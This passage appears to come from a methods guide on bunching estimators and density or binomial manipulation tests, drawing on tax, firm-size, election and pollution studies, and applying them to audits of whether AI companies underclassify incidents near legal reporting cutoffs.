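An analyst can calculate the width from the excess and the height. The width shows how far people were willing to change their income, and the analyst can use it to calculate the *elasticity*, the percentage change in reported income when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) uses Saez's approximation to estimate an elasticity of 0.77 for married self-employed Americans.

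Chetty and colleagues estimated an excess that was spread around a cutoff instead of sitting exactly on it. They studied Danish wage earners from 1994 to 2001 near the income cutoff for the top tax, above which workers keep about 30% less of each extra krone. They had 6.8 million observations within 50,000 kroner of the cutoff, so they could use histogram bars only 1,000 kroner wide. They left out the bars within 7,500 kroner of the cutoff and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the rest.

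Chetty and colleagues' first estimate of the excess was too high. The people at the kink had come from higher incomes, which left the bars to the right of the kink slightly too short, so a curve fitted to them underestimated the counterfactual. To correct this, they raised the curve to the right of the kink until the area under it matched the actual number of taxpayers. The excess was then 0.81 times the average height of the curve, with a standard error of 0.05. It was 1.79 for married women, 0.25 for single men, 3.54 for schoolteachers and zero for people in the military.

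Pakistan's income tax had notches instead of kinks. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so a self-employed worker who earned one rupee more than 300,000 owed about 7,500 rupees more in tax. Someone just above a notch could work less and keep more money after tax. Nobody should choose an income in this range, so it is useful for measuring how many people fail to respond to the notch.

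Kleven and Waseem used about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008 and found sharp piles below every notch. Among self-employed people who did not report round thousands, the excess was 16 to 44 times the height of the counterfactual. Yet 50% to 80% of the self-employed people who would have been in the range where nobody should be stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as inattention and the effort of changing one's income. The published version, *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), combines the pile and the gap to separate frictions from the underlying response.

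In the $1 million example, the first bar above the cutoff still contains 7 of the 18.2 incidents expected there, or 38%. That is a strong response compared with that of the Pakistani taxpayers. Some of the seven presumably involve companies that recorded the correct damage figure, which would count as a friction in the tax model.

The analyst can't directly compare the excess ratios of 44 in Pakistan, 0.81 in Denmark and 0.85 in the example, because the ratio depends on the width of the bars. If the analyst halved the $100,000 bars, the same 18.8 extra incidents would be divided by about 11 expected ones, and the ratio would rise from 0.85 to 1.7. Multiplying the ratio by the bar width is safer, because the result is about $85,000 either way.

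### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and a profit-sharing plan. Tax data show many more firms with 49 employees than with 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this drop to estimate what the duties cost.

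Garicano and colleagues fitted a power law instead of a polynomial, since the number of firms normally falls with size that way. The curve breaks around 50 employees, with a bulge that begins at about 46 and a valley that extends to about 59. Beyond the valley, the power law resumes at a lower level. They concluded that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. This figure comes mainly from the lower level above the valley, which implies that the rules also made large firms smaller. That part of the method doesn't carry over to incident reports, because a company has no reason to understate a $5 million incident as $4.8 million when both are reportable.

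When they simulated much larger errors in firm size, the break at 50 became almost impossible to see. An analyst should therefore plot the severity figure the company used for its legal decision. Rougher estimates from news reports would scatter incidents across the cutoff and could hide real bunching.

Under-reporting may also explain the French spike. Tax returns contain the headcount that the employer declares. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the same number from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one worker, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

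Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting was a major factor, because of the heavy fines and even prison sentences it could bring. They also reported that the jump appeared, though less clearly, in a headcount based on payroll data. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that a wrong headcount on a tax return carries no tax penalty. Together with the staircase, this makes underreporting the better explanation for most of the spike, which the estimator alone could not have established.

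### Changing the window and the curve

The $1 million example assumes that the curve used for its expected counts is correct. An analyst with only the seven bars would have to choose a curve and a window, and those choices would affect the estimate.

| Curve fitted to the outside bars | Affected window | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, 1/*x* | $0.9–1.3 million | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| Power law, 1/*x* | $0.8–1.3 million | 18.7 | 18.4 |
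| Power law, 1/*x* | $0.9–1.1 million | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Exponential decline | $0.9–1.3 million | 17.2 | 21.0 |
| Second-degree polynomial | $0.9–1.3 million | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| Straight line | $0.9–1.3 million | 14.7 | 27.4 |
| Straight line | $0.8–1.3 million | 9.5 | 30.0 |

Widening the excluded window barely changes the estimated excess if the fitted curve has the right shape, though the estimate becomes slightly less precise because fewer bars are left to fit. If the curve has the wrong shape, widening the window can make the estimate much worse. The straight line runs too high across the middle of the histogram, and excluding the bar at $0.8–0.9 million removes the last bar that pulled it down, so the estimated excess falls by a third.

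Too narrow a window causes a different error. If it ends at $1.1 million, the analyst treats the nine incidents in the next bar as a normal count, although six are missing. The curve is then too low, and the estimated missing mass falls to about half of the excess.

The excess is positive in every row, and with the original window it stays between 14.7 and 19.5. The estimate of the missing mass is much less reliable because it is summed over three bars, which triples any error in the height of the curve. An auditor who used the straight line would find 12.7 more incidents missing above the cutoff than appeared below it, and might accuse companies of hiding a dozen incidents that never existed. The auditor should first check whether another reasonable curve removes the difference.

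One estimate by Chetty and colleagues failed such a check. At a smaller Danish kink, where the take-home share falls by only about 10%, they found an excess of 0.06, which shrank to zero as they raised the degree of the polynomial. The excess at the top tax kink barely changed.

Analysts have some discretion here too. Kleven and Waseem chose the degree of the polynomial and the edges of the window so that the counterfactual looked credible, then tested other values. This approach is defensible in a study of tax policy with a million returns a year. An auditor who might accuse a company of misconduct should write down the bar width, the window and the curve before seeing the counts near the cutoff. Otherwise, the company's lawyers will reasonably ask how many versions the auditor tried.

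### Testing only for a jump at the cutoff

A density test, like the one Fisman and Wang ran on the Chinese death ceilings, avoids most of these choices because it doesn't estimate how many incidents companies moved.

McCrary introduced the best-known version in 2008 for a different purpose. Researchers often compare people just below and just above a cutoff, such as students who barely failed or barely passed an exam, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. If students can alter their own scores, the comparison is invalid, and a jump in the number of students at the passing mark suggests that this has happened. According to *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024), researchers use such comparisons when people can't fully control which side they land on, and bunching methods when they can. An auditor of incident records would treat the jump as the finding, not as a problem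 with the data.

McCrary's test sorts cases into very narrow bars, smooths them separately on each side of the cutoff, and compares the two heights where they meet. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, proposed a version that doesn't need bars. It starts from the cumulative distribution, the share of incidents at or below each damage figure. This curve climbs steeply where incidents are common and slowly where they are rare, so its slope at any point is the frequency there. The test fits a short polynomial to the curve on each side, takes the two slopes at the cutoff, and calculates

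*T* = (frequency just above − frequency just below) / standard error of the difference.

A value of *T* below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The analyst must also choose how wide a range of damage values to include on each side of the cutoff. A narrow range leaves few incidents, while a wide one lets incidents far from the cutoff influence the estimate there.

The bars in the example allow a rough calculation. There are 7 incidents just above the cutoff and 41 just below, so the gap on a log scale is ln(7/41) = −1.77, with a standard error of about 0.41. Part of this gap arises because larger incidents are rarer. Without a cutoff, there would be 18.2 incidents in the upper bar and 22.2 in the lower, a gap of −0.20. Subtracting that leaves −1.57, which is 3.8 standard errors from zero. A proper density test measures both frequencies at the cutoff itself, where the difference due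 to incident size disappears.

*Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (2024) extends McCrary's approach to rules with several cutoffs by testing each measure only among the cases that meet the other conditions. This suits rules that require a case to pass every cutoff. Under SB 53, crossing either cutoff is enough, so the analyst should instead test each measure only among incidents that don't cross the other cutoff.

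A density test is the better choice when the auditor only needs to know whether the number of incidents changes abruptly at the cutoff, or has too little data far from it to fit a believable curve. But a test that uses only the incidents nearest the cutoff may miss the excess if companies avoid figures suspiciously close to $1 million and record $920,000 instead.

The test also responds to non-reporting much as it does to underclassification. Suppose the 18 missing incidents were absent from the logs, leaving 22 just below the cutoff and 7 just above. The jump would still be large, but the notch estimator would give an excess of zero and a missing mass of 18. An auditor with enough data should therefore use both methods.

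### Why the size of a response is hard to recover

Saez's approach divides the excess by the height of the counterfactual distribution to get the width of the range that people came from. Nobody can observe that height, because those people have moved. Suppose that 18.8 incidents moved below the $1 million cutoff, and that every company within a certain distance above it responded. The incidents came from within $63,000 of the cutoff if there would otherwise have been 30 per $100,000 above it, but from as far as $188,000 away if there would have been only 10.

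This problem has no general solution for kinks. Bertanha and colleagues credit Blomquist and Newey with the first proof, in 2017, and Blomquist, Newey and two co-authors had explained the intuition in 2015. For any elasticity, some distribution of taxpayers would produce exactly the observed histogram, so even unlimited data wouldn't determine the elasticity. The early studies got a single number only by assuming a shape, such as a straight line, for the hidden part of the distribution.

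Bertanha and colleagues looked at how much this matters in practice. Limiting how steeply the distribution can rise or fall narrows the range of possible elasticities. For married self-employed Americans, a cautious limit gave an elasticity of at least 0.48. A model that also used taxpayers' other characteristics gave 0.55, compared with 0.77 from Saez's approximation. By one standard formula, the best top tax rate would be 48% with an elasticity of 0.48 and 37% with 0.77, so the choice of assumption could change tax policy.

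Notches would avoid this problem if the stretch above them were empty, because its width would show how far people were willing to move. The stretch is rarely empty in real data, and it isn't empty in the $1 million example either. Kleven and Waseem deal with this by calculating a lower and an upper limit.

Their approach can be applied loosely to the example. If no company had any friction, the excess of 18.8 would mean that incidents came from within $104,000 of the cutoff. But only 62% of the incidents in the first bar moved. Dividing the excess by 0.62 to allow for this gives about 30 incidents, which would have come from within about $180,000 of the cutoff. The upper limit is the point where the recorded counts rejoin the curve, about $300,000 above the cutoff.

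These differences greatly affect estimates of how costly companies think a report is. In the earlier decision model, the cost of crossing the line is proportional to the square of the largest worthwhile understatement, so the same histogram implies a cost more than eight times as high for a range of $300,000 as for a range of $104,000. Garicano and colleagues' French estimate of 2.3% has a similar weakness. It depends on how quickly a firm's output per worker falls as it grows, a rate they took from other research. Other rates they tried gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

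### What an auditor still needs to assume

An auditor can decide whether to open a company's files without knowing an elasticity or the cost of a report. According to *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022), bunching is compelling evidence that people responded in *some* way, as long as the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. The criticism by Blomquist, Newey and others is about the size of the response, so it doesn't affect this conclusion.

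The smoothness condition still matters, but a smooth distribution can have a hump just below $1 million. Limiting the steepness helps here as well. To produce the recorded counts without any response to the cutoff, the frequency of incidents would have to rise by almost half from one bar to the next, fall by five-sixths in the following bar, and then partly recover. There is no obvious reason for accidents to follow this pattern at exactly the figure named in a law, but rounding damage estimates to $1 million might produce it, as might insurance policies with a $1 million limit.

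The best protection against a wrong curve is real data from a time or place without the cutoff. Chetty and colleagues could do this because Denmark moved its top tax threshold every year, and the pile of taxpayers moved with it. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* suggests comparing the histogram with one from before the threshold changed, or from another jurisdiction. For the invented state law, the auditor could use the same companies' incidents from the years before it took effect. If their old logs contain 22 incidents between $0.9 million and $1 million for every 18 in the next bar, that ratio gives the auditor a counterfactual that doesn't depend on a formula. But companies that had no duty to report may not have kept such logs, or may have estimated damage less carefully, so the auditor would first have to check that the old and new figures measure the same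 thing.

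## Testing casualty counts and small samples

Casualties are counted in whole numbers, so no value lies between 50 and 51, whereas damage figures can fall almost anywhere near a cutoff. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, warns that the usual density tests can perform poorly on discrete measures like casualty counts. These tests rely on smooth curves, but casualty counts take only separate values, most of which have no incidents when the sample is small.

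Severe incidents are also rare. In Liu's records of Chinese workplace accidents, the average death toll was 3.25, but the worst accident killed 300. A register of AI incidents with a similar spread could hold thousands of cases but only a handful with 41 to 60 casualties.

An analyst can't fit a believable curve to a histogram whose bars each hold zero, one or two incidents. A simpler method is to count the incidents in a window on each side of the cutoff, then calculate the exact probability of that split if nobody had moved any incidents across the cutoff.

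### An exact test with two windows

The simplest version of the test treats each case as a coin toss. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) applies it to 100 Turkish municipalities where an Islamic party won or lost by no more than two percentage points. The party won 53. In 100 tosses, a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 62% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that anyone manipulated the close results. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes this binomial test as a useful complement to density tests, because it works for whole-number measures and its probabilities are exact even in small samples.

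A fair coin is the wrong comparison for casualties, since smaller incidents are more common. Suppose that casualties follow the same 1/*x* rule as damage in the $1 million example. Among *N* incidents with 10 or more casualties, 10*N*/*x* then have at least *x*. The expected numbers in the windows on either side of a "more than 50" cutoff are

41 to 50 casualties: 10*N*/41 − 10*N*/51 = 0.048*N*

51 to 60 casualties: 10*N*/51 − 10*N*/61 = 0.032*N*

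Of the incidents in these two windows, 59.8% should therefore fall below the cutoff even if every company is honest. If *s* is that share, the chance of finding at least *b* of *n* incidents in the lower window is

sum over *k* from *b* to *n* of C(*n*, *k*) × *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* incidents from *n*.

Suppose a register has 20 incidents with 41 to 50 casualties and 5 with 51 to 60. With *s* = 0.598, the chance of 20 or more falling in the lower window is 2.8%, which is fairly good evidence of bunching. Assuming that each incident is equally likely to fall in either window would give 0.2%, which overstates the evidence. That assumption could also cast suspicion on honest companies. In a register of 100 incidents, the 1/*x* rule predicts about 60 below the cutoff and 40 above, but with even odds, 60 or more would fall below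 it only about 3% of the time.

The second volume of Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik's *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) describes a similar problem with college grades. In its example, 208 students had the lowest average that avoided academic probation, and 67 had the highest average that led to it. If each student were equally likely to have either average, a split this uneven would almost never occur. Students may have appealed their grades to avoid probation, and the book suggests looking for records of such appeals. But some averages may also be more common than others because of how courses and credits add up. If researchers could estimate how likely each average is for that reason alone, they could use those probabilities in place of one-half, just as the casualty test uses 59.8%.

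Narrower windows make the assumed tail matter less. The expected share below the cutoff is 54.9% when comparing 46 to 50 casualties with 51 to 55, and 51.0% when comparing only 50 with 51. But even the five-casualty windows leave out about half of the incidents. The 2019 volume suggests repeating the test over several windows of increasing width, though an auditor should choose the main one in advance.

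### Frandsen's test for whole-number measures

Frandsen's test compares the number of cases at one value with the numbers at the two adjacent values, and it doesn't require the analyst to know how fast the tail falls. If the frequencies lie on a straight line, the middle value should account for a third of the cases at all three values.

Real frequencies usually curve a little, so the analyst chooses a constant *K* that limits how far the middle frequency may be from the average of its neighbors. A *K* of 0.1 allows a difference of 10%. In Frandsen's code, *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable*, the expected share in the middle lies between (1 − *K*)/(3 − *K*) and (1 + *K*)/(3 + *K*), or between 31.0% and 35.5% for *K* = 0.1.

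The code takes the nearest values that occur in the data as neighbors. In a sparse register, the neighbors of 51 might be 44 and 63, which are too far away for a useful comparison. The analyst should therefore group the casualty counts first, for instance into bins of ten. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) also notes that Frandsen's test may be preferable when a measure has only a moderate number of distinct values.

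If the same register has 7 incidents with 61 to 70 casualties, the three groups hold 20, 5 and 7, or 32 in all. With *K* = 0.1, the chance of five or fewer in the middle group is at most 3.9%. With *K* = 0 it would be 2.2%, and with *K* = 0.3 as much as 12.7%. The result therefore depends on *K*, which, as *Regression Discontinuity Designs* points out, the researcher has to choose by hand. The 1/*x* rule puts the middle group about 9% below the average of its neighbors, so *K* = 0.1 is reasonable here, but with groups this wide it could not be much smaller.

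Frandsen applied the test to vote counts in elections on whether to unionize. In close elections, he found signs of manipulation that favored employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board and unions otherwise. As with casualties, officials can sometimes dispute votes one at a time, and a single vote can change the legal outcome.

Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, object that comparing the total number of cases on each side of a cutoff can miss some kinds of manipulation, because totals can hide differences in how cases are spread within each side. They instead divide each side into nine slices and compare the slices. They acknowledge that the approximation behind this method gets worse with fewer cases, so the method would be of little use with five incidents above the cutoff.

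### How many incidents would it take?

A test's *power* is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If companies move half of the incidents with 51 to 60 casualties into the lower window, the share below the cutoff rises from 59.8% to 79.9%. An auditor might want an 80% chance of detecting this, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of incidents needed in the two windows is

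*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.598 × 0.402) + 0.842 × √(0.799 × 0.201)) / (0.799 − 0.598)]² ≈ 32.

Only 8% of incidents with 10 or more casualties fall in these windows, so the register would need about 400 incidents of that size. The formula is an approximation. With the exact test, 33 incidents in the windows give a power of just under 80%, and 36 is the smallest number that gives more than 80%.

With a smaller register, the test can detect only more extreme underclassification. The next table gives the share of incidents that companies would have to move out of the upper window for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

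| Incidents in the two windows | Expected number with 10 or more casualties | Share moved that the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75 | 91% |
| 10 | 125 | 79% |
| 20 | 250 | 61% |
| 33 | 410 | 50% |
| 140 | 1,750 | 25% |

The test needs at least six incidents in the windows to give a significant result. The probability that five of five incidents fall below the cutoff by chance is 0.598⁵, or 0.076, which is above the 5% limit. For six of six, it is 0.046. A company could therefore understate all of its first five incidents in this range without the test detecting it.

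These numbers depend on the 1/*x* rule holding. A steeper tail makes incidents near 50 casualties rarer and raises the share expected below the cutoff, so the register has to be larger.

| Number with at least *x* casualties falls as | Expected share below the cutoff | Incidents needed in the windows | Incidents needed with 10 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*x* | 59.8% | 32 | 400 |
| 1/*x*^1.5 | 62.2% | 36 | 660 |
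| 1/*x*² | 64.5% | 39 | 1,200 |
| 1/*x*³ | 69.0% | 47 | 4,700 |

The Chinese data suggest that 1/*x* is optimistic. If accidents had followed that rule from one death up to 300, the average toll would have been about six deaths instead of the observed 3.25. The database probably also leaves out many small accidents, so the true average was probably even lower. AI incidents may follow a different pattern, but there is no particular reason to expect a more favorable one.

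An analyst who assumes the wrong tail can also mistake honest records for bunching. With 33 incidents in the windows, finding 25 or more below the cutoff would be significant under the 1/*x* rule. Honest companies would produce that result 4% of the time if the rule were right, but 12% of the time if the true tail fell as 1/*x*².

The number of real cases falls far short of these requirements. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a frontier model causing anywhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The AI Incident Database also covers other kinds of AI, but it would contain 400 incidents with 10 or more casualties only if a quarter of its entries were that severe, and many of them are scams. It includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total, but the flight-control software was not a frontier model, and each crash killed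 far more than 60 people.

Even if AI incidents with 10 or more casualties began to occur once a month, a register would take 33 years to record 400. Preventing incidents that frequent would be much more urgent than testing for bunching at SB 53's casualty cutoff.

### When the cutoff is one injury

Incidents near SB 53's one-injury cutoff for loss of control, or Europe's one-death cutoff, should be far more common. But the tests above don't work for them, because the only count below either cutoff is zero.

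Most incidents hurt nobody, so there will always be many with zero injuries. Suppose that AI developers lose control of their models 316 times, with no injuries in 300 cases, one injury in 12 and two injuries in 4. If companies record half of the one-injury cases as harmless, the counts become 306, 6 and 4. Chance alone typically moves a count of 300 by about 17, so nobody would notice the extra six. Frandsen's test also fails here, because it assumes that the honest count at one injury would be close to the average of 300 and 4, which is 152. It would therefore indicate manipulation even if companies had recorded every case correctly.

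The analyst could instead estimate the number of one-injury incidents from the larger ones. Under the 1/*x* rule, incidents with one injury should be three times as common as those with two. Too few one-injury incidents would suggest underclassification, since a company has to dismiss only one injury to avoid reporting the incident. But the same shortage can appear when records miss many small accidents. In Liu's database, the 1/*x* rule would imply that thousands of two-death accidents were missing.

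Comparing companies is more promising. Suppose companies A and B each log 100 cases of loss of control, and A records injuries in 10 but B in only 2. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 3% of the time. B might be hiding injuries, or its models might write software while A's operate warehouse robots. The analyst should therefore compare incidents that involve similar uses. Even then, a gap is only a reason to examine B's files.

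Death counts can help distinguish safer companies from less candid ones. *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2014) treats workplace deaths as less affected by reporting differences than lesser injuries are. If two companies' warehouse robots cause similar numbers of deaths, but one company records 40 injuries and the other 5, the second company may not be recording all its injuries. This method requires enough deaths to compare, and it won't work for Europe's cutoff of one death.

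For a single company, the analyst can compare two sources on the same incidents. Suppose the company and its customers both describe 60 incidents, and in six of them they disagree about whether anyone was hurt. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the company recorded no injury in all six. This test needs only a handful of disagreements, unlike the test at 50 casualties, which needs many more cases. But customers who hope for compensation may exaggerate, so hospital records would make a better second source.

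### Pooling different cutoffs

A researcher with too few incidents near one cutoff could pool incidents from several cutoffs by dividing each incident's severity by its legal cutoff. An incident with 45 casualties and a cutoff of 50 would become 0.9, as would one with $900 million in damage and a cutoff of $1 billion. The researcher would then look for an excess of incidents just below 1.

Government bodies in Colombia can use quicker, less competitive procedures for purchases below a cutoff that depends on the body's budget and changes every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) expressed each purchase as a multiple of its small-purchase cutoff so that they could pool purchases from different bodies. They had 167,349 purchases between half and one and a half times the cutoff, from 2,579 bodies, and estimated an excess of 49,631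 just below it. Few individual bodies could have provided enough purchases for a clear result.

The details of the rescaling matter more for whole numbers. Colombian law allows the quicker procedure at exactly the cutoff, so Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño counted purchases with a rescaled value of exactly 1 as below the cutoff. The same treatment is correct for 50 casualties under SB 53, where the duty begins at 51. It would be wrong for the US health data rule, where a breach affecting exactly 500 people already requires prompt notice. A one-injury cutoff can't go into the pool, because no whole number lies between 0 and 1.

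The 1/*x* rule is convenient for pooling because about 60% of the incidents within 20% of any cutoff should fall below it, so the researcher can test the pooled counts against one expected share. But damage probably has a different tail from casualties, so each type of incident should have its own expected share.

Pooling also assumes that the cases are independent. California and New York use the same cutoff, so one incident could appear in both states' files. If five incidents were all below the cutoff and an analyst counted each one twice, the probability would appear to be 0.6% instead of 7.6%. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño faced the same problem because the Colombian records listed some purchases once for each stage of the process. Counting every entry would have counted each purchase of one type 2.9 times on average.

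Incidents can also be dependent when many come from one company. If its medical adviser defines "serious injury" narrowly, that decision could put six incidents below the cutoff, and the test would count them as six independent pieces of evidence. The analyst should repeat the test, leaving out one company at a time. If the result disappears when one company is left out, the analyst should attribute it to that company rather than to the industry.

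Pooling incidents from honest and dishonest companies can hide the dishonest ones. If half of the incidents come from companies that move 50% of their cases below the cutoff and half from companies that move none, the pooled rate is 25%. Detecting that rate takes about 140 incidents in the windows, whereas testing the dishonest companies alone would take only 32. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) points out that pooling averages over differences between cutoffs. In Colombia, a single pooled figure would have hidden that the shortage above the small-purchase cutoff was 44% as large as the excess below it for national agencies, but only 31% for local and regional governments.

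Pooling works best when the cutoffs and incidents are similar. If a researcher combined thousands of minor self-driving car crashes near a $1,000 cutoff with a few disasters near a $1 billion cutoff, the estimate would be very precise, but it would mostly reflect how companies value damage from minor crashes.

Cutoffs on the same scale need separate ranges as well. A Chinese accident with 20 deaths is above the 10-death cutoff and below the 30-death cutoff, so a pooled sample could count it twice, once as above a cutoff and once as below one. In their second volume, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik suggest dividing the range at a point between the two cutoffs, so that each case belongs to only one comparison.

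### When the test finds nothing

With so few incidents, tests will most likely find nothing significant for years. An official could easily misread this as proof that companies classify their incidents honestly. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors about the same mistake in clinical trials, where a small study can miss a useful treatment.

Suppose an auditor finds seven incidents in the lower window and three in the upper. Honest companies would produce at least seven below the cutoff 38% of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant. But the same counts are also consistent, at the 95% level, with companies having moved up to 78% of the incidents that belonged above the cutoff to below it. The auditor has learned very little, so a headline of "no evidence of underclassification" would be misleading.

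Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, argues that economists often take an insignificant result as evidence that manipulation is negligible, even with much larger samples. Fitzgerald ran 45 manipulation tests with data from 36 publications. In more than 44% of them, the data couldn't rule out a 50% jump in the number of cases at the cutoff.

He recommends equivalence tests, which assume that manipulation is at least as large as some amount that would matter. The analyst calls it negligible only if the data reject that assumption. *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hartman 2020) developed similar tests for other checks on such studies. For casualties, an auditor might test whether companies moved at least half of the incidents out of the upper window. If companies moved none, the auditor would need about 28 incidents in the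 two windows to have an 80% chance of ruling out manipulation that large. Getting that many would take about 360 incidents with 10 or more casualties.

A test of four incidents cannot produce a significant result, because even if all four fell below the cutoff, honest companies would produce that result 13% of the time. A regulator who called companies honest after such a test could do real harm, since companies could cite the finding in court and officials might stop asking for the casualty lists. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* recommends reporting the smallest effect a study could have detected, rather than calculating power from the effect it found. For four incidents, the regulator would have to report that the test could not have detected underclassification of any size.

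## Ruling out rounding, real harm reduction and uneven recording

A significant test result means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the extra incidents below a cutoff, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. In the example of the state law with a $1 million cutoff, the companies' logs contained 41 incidents with damage between $0.9 million and $1 million, where the curve predicted about 22. Companies could have honestly ended up with these extra incidents by rounding their estimates, by stopping the damage before it reached $1 million, or by reviewing some estimates more carefully than others. An auditor should check these explanations before accusing anyone, because the companies' lawyers will offer them.

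### Round numbers

SB 53's cutoffs of 50 people and $1 billion are round numbers, and so is $1 million. People tend to estimate in round numbers, so reported values cluster there, a pattern called *heaping*. An incident at exactly $1 million needs no report, so a company that rounds both $970,000 and $1.03 million to $1 million unintentionally makes one reportable incident unreportable. Under the US health data rule, by contrast, rounding up to 500 makes a breach reportable.

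An auditor can measure ordinary rounding at figures that have no legal meaning. Suppose that 9 of the 41 incidents are recorded at exactly $1 million in damage. Under the 1/*x* rule, about 80 incidents should fall within 10% of $500,000, about 40 within 10% of $1 million and about 20 within 10% of $2 million. If 8 incidents are at exactly $500,000 and 2 at exactly $2 million, companies round about one estimate in ten to these figures. Rounding should then put about four incidents at exactly $1 million, which leaves about five of the nine unexplained.

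The auditor can also drop the round figure. Without the nine incidents at exactly $1 million, 32 remain in the bar below the cutoff. The curve predicted 22, but honest rounding would have moved about two of those to exactly $1 million, so 32 should be compared with 20. The probability of getting at least 32 by chance is less than 1%, so rounding to $1 million can't explain the whole pile. For casualties, dropping incidents with exactly 50 lowers the share expected in the window below the cutoff from 59.8% to 57.7%.

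This test is cautious because the nine dropped incidents may include some of the worst underclassification. A company that wants to avoid a report gains nothing by going below exactly $1 million.

In the list of US health data breaches, an analyst who compared the heap of reports at 500 people with those at other round numbers would misjudge it, because hospitals and insurers often enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder when they know that a breach is large enough to report but don't yet know how large. Vanwyk (2024), in *A Note About 500 Breach “Markers”*, found 49 such entries among the 488 reports filed in 2024 up to mid-September. One came from Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, which later raised its figure from 500 people to about 100 million. According to HIPAA Journal, the final count was 192.7 million.

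The placeholder comes from the law, so there is no reason to expect similar heaps at 400 or 600. An auditor who saw a heap only at 500 might suspect evasion, although these organizations had already reported their breaches. Checking whether anyone later replaced the figure is a better test. Vanwyk found that 38 of 53 placeholders from 2023 were still there in September 2024. If an AI company wrote "50 casualties" while it was still counting and never updated the entry, the incident would go unreported for an innocent reason.

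### What real effort looks like in the data

Shutting down a system early or restoring customers' data reduces the harm. Compensating victims afterward changes who bears the loss but not its size, so if a company subtracts compensation from its damage figure, the auditor should add it back.

Officials in Chinese cities could stay within a pollution limit by closing factories or requiring cleaner fuel on bad days, or by falsifying the readings. The central government used the number of "blue-sky days," when an air pollution index was 100 or lower, to evaluate these officials. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring got a full 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified. Below that level, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point.

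Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, explain why these responses should look different. Officials can control part of a city's pollution and push that part below the limit, but the rest depends on things like the wind, which raises some readings above the limit and lowers others. Real effort should therefore produce a hump of readings below the limit, with the number of readings declining smoothly across the limit. A sudden drop in that number exactly at the limit suggests that someone adjusted the figures once the pollution was known.

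Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. For PM10, the small airborne particles that caused most of the bad days, a density test found a sudden drop at the limit in 61 cities (55% of those tested), whereas chance alone would produce about six.

Ghanem and Zhang also tested sulfur dioxide, which caused only 9.2% of the bad days and so gave officials less reason to cheat. The test found a drop in 26 cities, or 23%. That is far fewer than for particles but over four times as many as chance would produce, so either some cities altered these readings too or the test was too sensitive. Altered readings seem more likely, because they found almost no drops for either pollutant when they repeated the test at 0.1 and 0.2 milligrams per cubic meter instead of the real limit of 0.15. If rounding had caused the drops, they should have been at least as common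 at those rounder numbers.

The rules required only 12 hours of valid particle measurements a day, so city officials could lower the average without inventing any readings by discarding the worst hours and blaming faulty equipment. Similarly, an AI company that leaves staff overtime out of a damage estimate lowers the total while using only correct numbers.

Ghanem and Zhang also checked reported pollution against an independent measure, visibility, which falls when the air is dirty. Weather stations record it, and their staff had no reason to help city officials. Ghanem and Zhang paired neighboring cities in the same province and compared their reported pollution on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain. An independent measure can reveal false readings that a density test misses, such as those lowered by the same amount every day.

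Reported pollution differed between the two cities in nine of the 13 pairs, at least in some weather conditions. The differences appeared mostly on clear days with little wind, when residents would have had trouble noticing that a reading was slightly too low. But neighboring cities can have different air for other reasons, such as distance from the coast, and the formal comparison doesn't identify which city in a pair changed its figures. It also found no difference in three pairs that included a city with a suspicious drop at the limit. Visibility is useful supporting evidence, though much weaker than a second pollution monitor would have been.

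The argument about wind applies to AI incidents if companies can't control the damage precisely. Suppose a company decides when to shut down a faulty system, but the final damage typically differs from its forecast by 10%. To stay below $1 million 99% of the time, it would have to aim for about $810,000. Its incidents would then mostly end up between $650,000 and $970,000, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. A company that adjusts its estimate after the damage is known can record $990,000 every time.

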